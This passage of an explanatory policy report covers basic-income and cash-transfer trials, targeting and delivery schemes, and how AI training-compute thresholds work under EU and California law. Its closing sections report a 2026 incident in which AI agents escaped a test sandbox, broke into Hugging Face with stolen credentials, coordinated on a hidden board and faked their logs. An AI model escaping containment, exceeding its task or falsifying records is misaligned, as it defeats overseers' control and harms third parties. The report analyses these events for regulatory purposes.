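Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Wellbeing and mental health improved in the first year but then returned to the control group's level. Physical health and net worth did not noticeably change. Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, replies that work fell significantly only among parents and people under 30. Vivalt and colleagues also found little change among older participants, but they treat such comparisons as exploratory.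 They add that recipients chose free time over money, which suggests they valued that time highly, and that the reduction in work cost the government only about 4 cents in lost tax per dollar paid.

Results from two other trials came out in 2025. In Germany, just over 100 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. They did not work less, and they were more satisfied with their lives, but a change of an hour or two a week could easily go undetected in a trial that small. In the American trial Baby's First Years, mothers on low incomes received either $333 or $20 a month. After four years, researchers found no significant differences between the two groups' children in language, behaviour or thinking skills.

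Results from poorer countries are more encouraging. The charity GiveDirectly is running a trial in rural Kenya with 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. Every adult in 44 villages was to receive about $22 a month for 12 years. Adults in 80 villages received the same monthly amount for two years, those in 71 received about the same two-year total as a lump sum, and those in the other 100 received nothing.

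Banerjee and colleagues surveyed the villages after nearly two years. In the 12-year villages, the net revenue of local businesses was about 50 per cent higher than in the unpaid villages. People worked as much as before, but they moved from farm wage labour to working for themselves. They also ate better and reported less depression. Businesses grew less in the two-year villages. Adults in all three paid groups had received similar amounts by then, so the promise of later money seems to have mattered.

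The lump sums helped business at least as much as the promise of 12 years of payments, but they helped mental health less. Andrew Zeitlin, an economist who had no part in the trial, called it "well-executed" in OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023). Two of the trial's authors are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports early results from a different Kenyan programme, which gave poor households about $1,000 each. Up to seven years later, they were spending about 12 per cent more than similar households. In 2025 Michael Walker, Edward Miguel and colleagues found that the same programme had cut infant deaths by nearly half. Only households with thatched roofs qualified, so some of the strongest evidence for cash comes from a targeted scheme. The gains don't always last.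 In a Ugandan programme that GiveDirectly also describes, they had largely faded after nine years, although male recipients coped better than other men when the pandemic arrived.

### What these trials leave untested

The OpenResearch trial was not universal, and donors paid for it, so nobody's taxes rose. Its thousand recipients, spread over 19 counties, including those around Dallas and Chicago, were too few to affect rents or wages. If every tenant in Chicago had an extra $1,000 a month, landlords might well raise rents to take some of it. Vivalt and colleagues say the effects of a full-scale programme need further study.

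The organisers also excluded some of the hardest cases: people in subsidised housing, people on disability insurance and anyone in a household that received Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. They did so because the payments might have made these people ineligible for that help. Illinois passed a law to let participants keep food stamps, childcare support and other benefits, but Texas protected only health insurance and energy assistance. The designers of a national UBI would have to decide which benefits millions of people could keep, and that decision would determine whether the poorest gained anything.

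The Kenyan trial comes closer to testing universality, because it pays everyone in a village. It could have detected a large change in local prices, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. The money also came from abroad, and no village received targeted payments, so the trial cannot show whether paying everyone works better than paying only the poor.

Alaska is a useful check because it has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found the dividend had no effect on overall employment but increased part-time work. They suggest extra spending in local shops may create enough jobs to offset any wish to work less, an effect that a trial with scattered recipients would miss. The comparison is limited because the dividend is small and funded by oil revenue.

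### Targeting in Indonesia and Peru

Hanna and Olken compared universal and targeted payments using survey data on about 264,000 Indonesian households and 46,000 Peruvian ones. Neither government can observe most people's incomes. In Indonesia 87.5 per cent of workers earn too little to pay income tax, and in Peru 79 per cent do. Officials instead visit homes and record visible features such as the roof, the floor and whether there is a refrigerator. A formula then predicts how much each household consumes, and the government pays the households below a cut-off.

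Hanna and Olken fitted each country's formula to half of its households and tested it on the other half. They measured exclusion error as the share of poor households that the formula excluded, and inclusion error as the share of other households that it included. A government had to include between 22 and 31 per cent of other households to reach 80 per cent of poor ones. A universal payment has no exclusion error and an inclusion error of 100 per cent.

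But a fixed budget then has to stretch much further. To weigh a larger payment against more mistakes, Hanna and Olken added up welfare across all households with a standard formula:

U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Here yᵢ is a household's income per person, bᵢ is its benefit per person, and ρ sets how much more a dollar is worth to a poor household than to a rich one. With ρ at 3, the best programme in Indonesia paid 19 per cent of the population and missed 58 per cent of the poor. The best one in Peru paid 18 per cent and missed 52 per cent. Both did much better than a universal payment with the same budget, and the results were similar with ρ at 1 or 5.

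A targeted programme could miss most of the poor and still raise total welfare more than a universal payment. Suppose two people live on $10 a week and eight live on $50, and the government has $10 a week to give away. A universal payment gives each person $1. A bad targeting formula gives $5 to one of the people on $10 and $5 to one of the people on $50. With ρ at 3, the universal payment raises total welfare by 0.0018 and the targeted one by 0.0028, because $5 makes such a difference to someone living on $10. The universal scheme would need about $17 a week to achieve the same gain.

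Hanna and Olken note that voters may support a bigger budget if they all receive something. If voters would accept a budget 70 per cent larger in this example, the universal scheme would match the targeted one. The formula also doesn't separately count the unfairness of paying one poor person and not another in the same position. Banerjee and colleagues add that the comparison leaves out the psychological burden of targeting.

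The saving on bureaucracy that supporters of UBI often stress was tiny, because targeting cost only 0.8 per cent of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7 per cent in Peru. A better argument for universality is that targeted schemes are hard to check. Governments keep their targeting formulas secret so that households don't hide assets to qualify. In Colombia, once people had learned the formula, suspiciously many scores fell just below the cut-off. But the secrecy means that a villager who is told she isn't on the list can't easily check. Targeted schemes can be made clearer, however. When the Indonesian government posted identity cards to families entitled to subsidised rice, those families received 26 per cent more of it than families in villages without the cards.

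These results apply to countries where the tax office knows little about most people. In the United States, the government could recover much of a universal payment from the better-off through taxes. Indonesia's government would have to raise rates sharply on the few people who pay income tax, or tax what everyone buys.

### Delivery at national scale

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government sent money to most of the country. President Trump signed the first round of payments into law on 27 March 2020, with $1,200 for each adult and less for people who earned over $75,000. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already had incomes and bank details from earlier tax returns, so the first deposits arrived about two weeks later. By early June, the IRS had sent 159 million payments, worth $267 billion. Many people who lost their jobs waited longer for unemployment benefits, because state offices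 had to approve each claim.

Most of the people the IRS missed were too poor to have filed a tax return. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, estimated that 12 million people were at risk of missing out, about 9 million of them in households receiving food stamps or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The agencies that ran means-tested programs therefore had better records of the poor than the IRS, which ran the near-universal payment. The IRS also sent almost 1.1 million payments to people who had died. In December 2024 it was still correcting omissions from the third round, with $2.4 billion for about a million people who had filed returns but not claimed the money.

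The payments also bear on Musk's claim about inflation. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated in 2022 that American pandemic support as a whole may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Goods were in unusually short supply at the time, whereas Musk expects robots to make them plentiful.

Iran tried something closer to a permanent basic income. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the subsidised prices of fuel and bread and began paying 455,000 rials per person per month, then worth about $45. It had planned to pay only poorer households and asked families to report their incomes, but it dropped the plan after people complained about how it had classified them. More than 70 million people, nearly the whole population, received the money. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found that the payments did not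 reduce work overall, although they were worth more than a quarter of a typical household's income.

Iran found it easier to reach people than to maintain the payment's value. Paying everyone solved the problem of whom to pay, but Iran had no settled procedure for revising the amount. The law did not link it to inflation, which passed 30 per cent a year, and the higher fuel prices did not raise enough to cover the cost. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials, worth about $4 at the market exchange rate by 2019. When the government asked better-off Iranians to give up the payment in 2014, only about 2.4 million did. In 2022 the government introduced larger payments but excluded the richest tenth of households.

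Britain simplified benefits in another way with Universal Credit, which is means-tested despite its name. In 2013 it began to replace six benefits with one monthly payment. Above an allowance, each extra pound of earnings now reduces the payment by 55 pence. Employers report wages to the tax office whenever they pay staff, and a computer uses these reports to recalculate every award each month. The government expected to move everyone to the new system by 2017, but it was still moving people in 2025.

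The formula is simple, but it depends on monthly assessments. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment because the calculation needs a full month of earnings data. Those who can't wait can take an advance, but have to repay it from later payments. Paydays caused another problem. Suppose a worker earns £1,200 a month and has an allowance of £400. The system normally deducts 55 per cent of £800, or £440, each month, which makes £880 over two months. If a bank holiday brings one payday forward, both wages may fall in the same assessment month. The system then deducts 55 per cent of £2,000, or £1,100, in that month and nothing in the other, so the worker loses £220 on the same earnings.

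Officials knew about this and declined to fix it, partly because they wanted the system to stay automatic. Four working mothers sued, including a school dinner lady who was losing about £500 a year. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the refusal was irrational, and the government changed the rules that November. The error kept recurring until people outside the system forced a correction, as defenders of institutional detail would predict.

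Universal Credit also handled a surge in claims that the older benefits would have struggled to cope with. In the second half of March 2020 about 950,000 people claimed it, compared with around 100,000 in a normal fortnight, and the department paid most of them on time. It relaxed its checks to do so, and overpayments rose from 9.4 per cent of spending to 14.5 per cent the following year. A universal payment would have avoided most of these errors because it does not depend on what people say they earn.

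### Paying first and checking income later

Britain has recently tried both approaches with the same payment. Until 2024 nearly all pensioners received £200 or £300 towards winter heating. That July the government restricted it to people on Pension Credit and a few other benefits, which would have cut the number of recipients from about 10.8 million to 1.5 million. Many poor pensioners do not claim Pension Credit, so they stood to lose the heating money as well. In June 2025 the government reversed the restriction for England and Wales. It now pays almost every pensioner there, and the tax office takes the money back from those with incomes above £35,000.

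This removed the failure caused by making people apply. It also moved the income test to an office that already knew most pensioners' incomes and could correct a mistake after the heating bill was paid. The approach works much less well where tax records are poor, as in Peru, and it doesn't help anyone missing from the payment list.

Altman's fund would make the tax side harder to administer. His essay suggests a corps of federal assessors to value land, a revenue test to stop companies moving abroad, special terms for private companies and a constitutional amendment to stop voters raising their own payments. In the GovAI discussion, the tax scholar William Gale liked making everyone an owner but worried about valuation and avoidance, since people can move their wealth into things the tax does not cover, such as gold, art and yachts. If the assessors got valuations wrong, everyone's payment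 would shrink, though no individual claimant would be turned away.

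## How compute thresholds work and why their meaning drifts

A compute threshold is fairly easy to apply because a developer only has to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas tax assessors under Altman's plan would have to guess what a buyer might pay for each piece of land. But the same amount of compute yields more capable models each year, so a threshold that lawmakers set in 2024 does not pick out the same kind of model in 2026.

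### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains where the six comes from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which is small unless the passages are very long.

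| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

These figures are close to those of two Llama models that Meta released in 2024. The smaller model would have crossed the EU threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger one would have crossed California's at about 41 trillion.

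A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running for 30 days at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 1.03 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines on general-purpose models, provided the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25.

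The simple formula suits dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 operations if the developer enters all the parameters, but training takes only about 3.6 × 10^24. The legal thresholds are measured in operations performed, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

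### What the total includes and who reports it

After the main training run, or pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. The European Commission tells developers to count the computation from these stages, and generally any other computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it allows several omissions.

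| Counted | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Testing the finished model |
| Generating private training text, including text the developer discards | Generating training text that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

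A developer that has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to write all 100.

California's SB 53 also adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and Carnegie Endowment (2025). But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. A journalist who compares such an estimate with either law's threshold may therefore wrongly conclude that a model falls below it.

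Developers calculate their own training compute. In the EU, a developer must estimate the total before it starts pre-training and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It reports the figure to two significant digits and describes how it calculated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the total for as long as it works on the model, because later training may raise it above the threshold.

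A company that modifies somebody else's model rarely takes on these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for the 405-billion-parameter model.

### The reasons for choosing compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of this measure in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Like the California Report, they value a figure that can be estimated before training begins. A company has to reserve thousands of chips in advance, so it has financial reasons to estimate its total compute accurately.

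Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer that uses the same methods with less computation gets a weaker model, but one that wants a low score on a particular test might train the model to fail it while keeping most of its other abilities. A cloud company can also confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data.

Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Few start-ups or university groups could spend that much, so the threshold left most of them out without a special exemption.

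The most disputed claim behind compute thresholds is that compute tracks risk. The argument is that more compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring more abilities, and a more able model can do more harm. All three relationships are imperfect. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8³, or about 0.51, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

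For that reason they wanted the threshold to be a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification, testing and perhaps some precautions, which the developer could drop if the tests found nothing alarming. Lasting restrictions should depend on the test results. Rules on discrimination, copyright and liability should not depend on compute at all, since a small model's output can also be discriminatory or copied.

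The law did not follow Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training computation. They recommended this partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent in the ordinary cases they knew of. That was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, especially for models that reason at length. Counting only pre-training would now miss much of the computation.

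### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, attacked the whole approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). She called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Much of her evidence, now dated, concerned small models that outperformed large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. The 180-billion-parameter Falcon model performed much worse than the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

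However, training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. The Commission's guidelines describe a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train and one with 3.8 billion that took only 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model was trained on about eleven times as much text. Llama 3 was also trained on more text than Falcon, about 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion. By the formula, it used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. Compute was therefore a better guide than size, but Falcon was still the weaker model despite using about five times as much compute.

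Hooker also doubted that anyone could say where a threshold belongs. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between compute and performance, predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text. They predict particular abilities much less reliably, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model exceeded that threshold sixfold but did not appear more dangerous than its predecessors.

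Some of Hooker's objections would apply wherever the threshold was set. Two models can have the same compute total even if only one has had safety training. A multilingual model needs more compute than a monolingual one, so a single threshold may penalise developers for serving more people. Products often combine several models, each with its own compute count. Hooker also cited Goodhart's law, warning that a loosely defined count would be easy to manipulate. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) repeated the warning for policymakers, though Cohere sold models and had a stake in the rules.

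She proposed a moving threshold instead. The EU, for example, counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 per cent of the median, so the line rises with wages. Regulators could similarly examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index combining compute with other measures. If developers released 200 models in a year, regulators would examine 10 to 20, a manageable and predictable number. But they would examine that many whether none of the models was dangerous or all of them were, and a developer could not be sure of its model's rank until its competitors had released theirs.

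### What her critics replied

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the thresholds' purpose, since neither the American order nor the EU Act treated compute as the final measure of risk. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written a month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, argued that if regulators dropped the threshold and judged every model by its abilities, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests, which start-ups could least afford. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argued that when a threshold only makes companies register their models, a mistake leads to little more than unnecessary paperwork.

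The paperwork argument works well for registration but is weaker for the EU, where developers whose models cross the threshold must also test them, reduce their risks and secure them against theft. It also doesn't cover the consequences of missing a dangerous model.

Hooker and her critics all want regulators to use other measures alongside compute, and Hooker, Heim and Koessler all expected any fixed threshold to need changing. They disagree mainly about timing, because the test results that would make up much of Hooker's index come too late to affect how a developer trains the model. The Commission's guidelines have since settled many of her questions about how to count operations, but they could not resolve her more basic complaint that the relationship between the count and the danger keeps changing.

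### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, for example by cleaning the training data or improving the model's design. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about two to six each year. The table applies three rates in this range to an ability that first required 10^26 operations.

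| Yearly reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Drops below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

At any of these rates, an ability that once required more compute than California's threshold would require less than the EU's within four years. The estimates describe general performance, though, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

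Meanwhile, a fixed threshold covers more and more models, because companies spend more on training and each dollar buys more computation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 about 165 models would have exceeded 10^25 operations and 81 would have exceeded 10^26. The threshold can therefore cover many models that have become ordinary while missing newly dangerous ones below it.

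Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models it is meant to catch. Suppose a legislature chose 10^25 in 2024, algorithms improve fourfold a year and the largest training runs also grow fourfold a year. By 2026, it would have to lower the threshold to about 6 × 10^23 to keep catching models of the same ability, or raise it to 1.6 × 10^26 to keep catching only the models closest to the frontier. The second figure is about 250 times the first. Heim and Koessler think the EU Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests that its threshold should follow the frontier. They add that a society with better defences could safely tolerate a higher threshold.

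Cheaper chips let more companies reach a given amount of training compute, but they don't change what a model trained with that amount can do. Heim and Koessler suspect that the drafters of the EU Act missed this distinction when they listed hardware efficiency among the reasons for changing the threshold.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can learn much of what the teacher does well without repeating the teacher's training.

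Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10^25 operations. It then generates a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 8 × 10^23. A student model with 30 billion parameters then trains on that text and nine trillion other tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total is 2.6 × 10^24, about an eighteenth of the teacher's. The figure correctly counts operations, but it is no longer much of a guide to where the student's abilities came from.

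The Commission had a reasonable case for excluding the compute used to train the teacher. If it counted, every student of a large model would exceed the threshold, including weak ones that run on a phone. But the exclusion makes a small total less reassuring in 2026 than it was when most developers trained their models from scratch.

A developer could deliberately use such techniques to stay below a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways compute totals can end up below it. Intent would be hard to prove, because distilled models are cheaper to run and companies would want them even if no law mentioned compute.

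### Thinking for longer

A trained model can also perform better with more inference compute, by reasoning at length before it answers or by trying many times. Suppose a model writes a working program in 10 per cent of its attempts. If 20 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. When an automatic test can pick out the working program, the user has a far more capable tool with no change in training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 20 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take about 2.8 × 10^16 operations, roughly one part in 200 million of its training compute.

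These gains have limits. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) found that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could compete with a 34-billion-parameter model while using less compute per question. With larger compute budgets, the small models stopped improving and the bigger ones did better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that extra thinking is most likely to beat extra size on hard problems with answers that someone can check. On open-ended tasks, there may be no easy way to recognise the best attempt, and a larger model may also make better use of the extra thinking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the gains depend on the task and the search method.

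A 2023 estimate suggested that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would be equivalent to between 3.2 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the EU line and possibly above California's. Hooker concluded that the training total misses too much. Heim and Koessler, using the same estimate, replied that larger models benefit from the same improvements, so the ranking of models changes less than their absolute ability. Their reply works if a threshold is meant to find the most advanced models. It doesn't help a regulator who worries about one fixed danger, such as useful advice on making a weapon, because a model can become able to give that advice without moving up the ranking.

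### What the laws leave uncovered

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging voluntary approach, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. Besides longer reasoning, he describes two ways ability now arises after training. Developers can put a modest model inside software that gives it tools, a memory and repeated attempts at a task. They can also compress a capable model until it runs on an ordinary computer, beyond the reach of any rule that relies on cloud companies. He suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons and retries. That hundredfold gap is an illustration, not a measurement, and is larger than the 2023 estimate would support.

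The gap in the EU is mainly in what triggers a developer's duties. Once a model exceeds the compute threshold, its developer has to keep assessing its risks throughout its life, including risks from how people use it. The developer of a model below the threshold does not have this duty unless the Commission designates the model individually. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that reasoning models might fall below the threshold unless officials read the Act's phrase about "cumulative" computation very broadly. Five months later the Commission did read it broadly for training, but it does not count the computation a model uses to answer users.

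Counting those operations would create new problems. If the 70-billion-parameter model gave a billion answers a day of 500 tokens each, it would use as much computation in 90 days as its training did. A threshold on total inference would therefore mostly measure popularity, and a weak chatbot could cross it by answering enough requests for recipes. A threshold on the compute used for each task would track the danger more closely. But as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, that figure would depend on how someone uses the model as well as on the model itself. The developer could not know it before training, and so would lose the advantage that made compute attractive as a measure.

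Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add rules for companies that run models. For example, cloud providers could verify who their large customers are or keep records of heavy use. Of the 20 mechanisms he examined, 15 use technology that commercial providers already operate, though not always reliably enough for a regulator. Monitoring individual requests would intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. His assessment applies only to large commercial providers. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no provider sees the requests.

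## What the compute thresholds covered and missed in 2026

In 2026 regulators in Europe and California could for the first time test their compute thresholds against the models developers were releasing and against a serious incident. California's law did not require OpenAI to tell the state that its models had broken into another company. It also does not cover most of the models Anthropic released that year.

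### The thresholds in force

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The table compares its threshold with the one in the EU AI Act.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No test | More than $500 million in revenue the previous year, for the heaviest duties |
| Can a developer above the line argue that its model should not count? | Yes | No |
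| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes, by designating it | No |

In California, any developer that has trained a model above the 10^26 compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). If there is an imminent threat, it must alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Developers that also meet the revenue test must publish a detailed safety framework and follow it. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment noted that outside analysts thought only a few models had exceeded the compute threshold.

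The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* points out that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Both states use essentially the same definition of a frontier model as California. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that share these frameworks' core elements. A mistake in California's definition could therefore affect several states.

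### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. Days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how it happened. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The test environment could reach the open internet only through a service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that the site might hold the answers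 to the test.

The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, citing the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a secret message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He could have meant the compute threshold or the law's definition of an incident. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which suggests he meant the definition.

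*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, causing death or injury | No known death or injury |
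| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No sign of harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known death or injury |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The last kind does not require harm, and agents that fake their own logs are deceiving somebody. But the law exempts deception during testing. KQED reads this exemption as covering the evaluation OpenAI was running, and Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) summarises the rule as applying only "outside of testing".

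The statute's exception is narrower than that summary suggests, because it covers only evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour. An Anthropic test that KQED also describes would fit it well. A researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, and it did. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or falsify their logs. So the state could reasonably have decided that the exception did not apply to OpenAI's case. It would then have had to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, a standard that officials might apply differently.

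Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives another explanation for the missing report. He says a review by the California Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (November 2026), blamed SB 53's reliance on the compute threshold. That would explain the missing report only if the models involved had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not said how many they used. The definition of an incident is enough to explain it without the threshold, and the Office of Emergency Services' own statement supports that explanation. Even if California had set the threshold at 10^25, the office could still have found that this was not a critical safety incident.

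Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 defined an incident more broadly, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But it also initially set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and applied only if the training had cost more than $100 million. If the models fell below California's current compute threshold, they would have fallen below SB 1047's too. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He later signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and a narrower definition of an incident.

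The gap in that definition was clear from the start. In September 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that developers would not have to disclose hacking that caused no harm. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, asks for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one is injured. The EU and California both use compute to decide which models to cover, but they ask for different information about those models.

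Because California required no report, the public had to rely on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators chose to publish. OpenAI limited the investigators to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. A report under SB 53 would have helped the state more than the public, since developers send these reports to the Office of Emergency Services and do not have to publish them.

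Mission Local says that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures about models at Anthropic and Meta, or an incident in May in which OpenAI agents took over a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. If almost nothing counts as an incident, officials can tell little about compliance from an absence of reports.

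OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, claiming that a lack of safeguards led to the attack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A court can consider whether a company took proper care even when its conduct falls outside a reporting rule, but only months or years after the event.

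The Government Operations Agency's review recommends broader incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals are not law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Broader reporting would address what happened in July. Standards for all companies would address models below the compute threshold, and by December there was good evidence that some of these were very capable.

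### Claude models below California's line

That month McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released in 2026, including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. SB 53 also counts those stages, so a difference in counting method can't put the models over the legal threshold.

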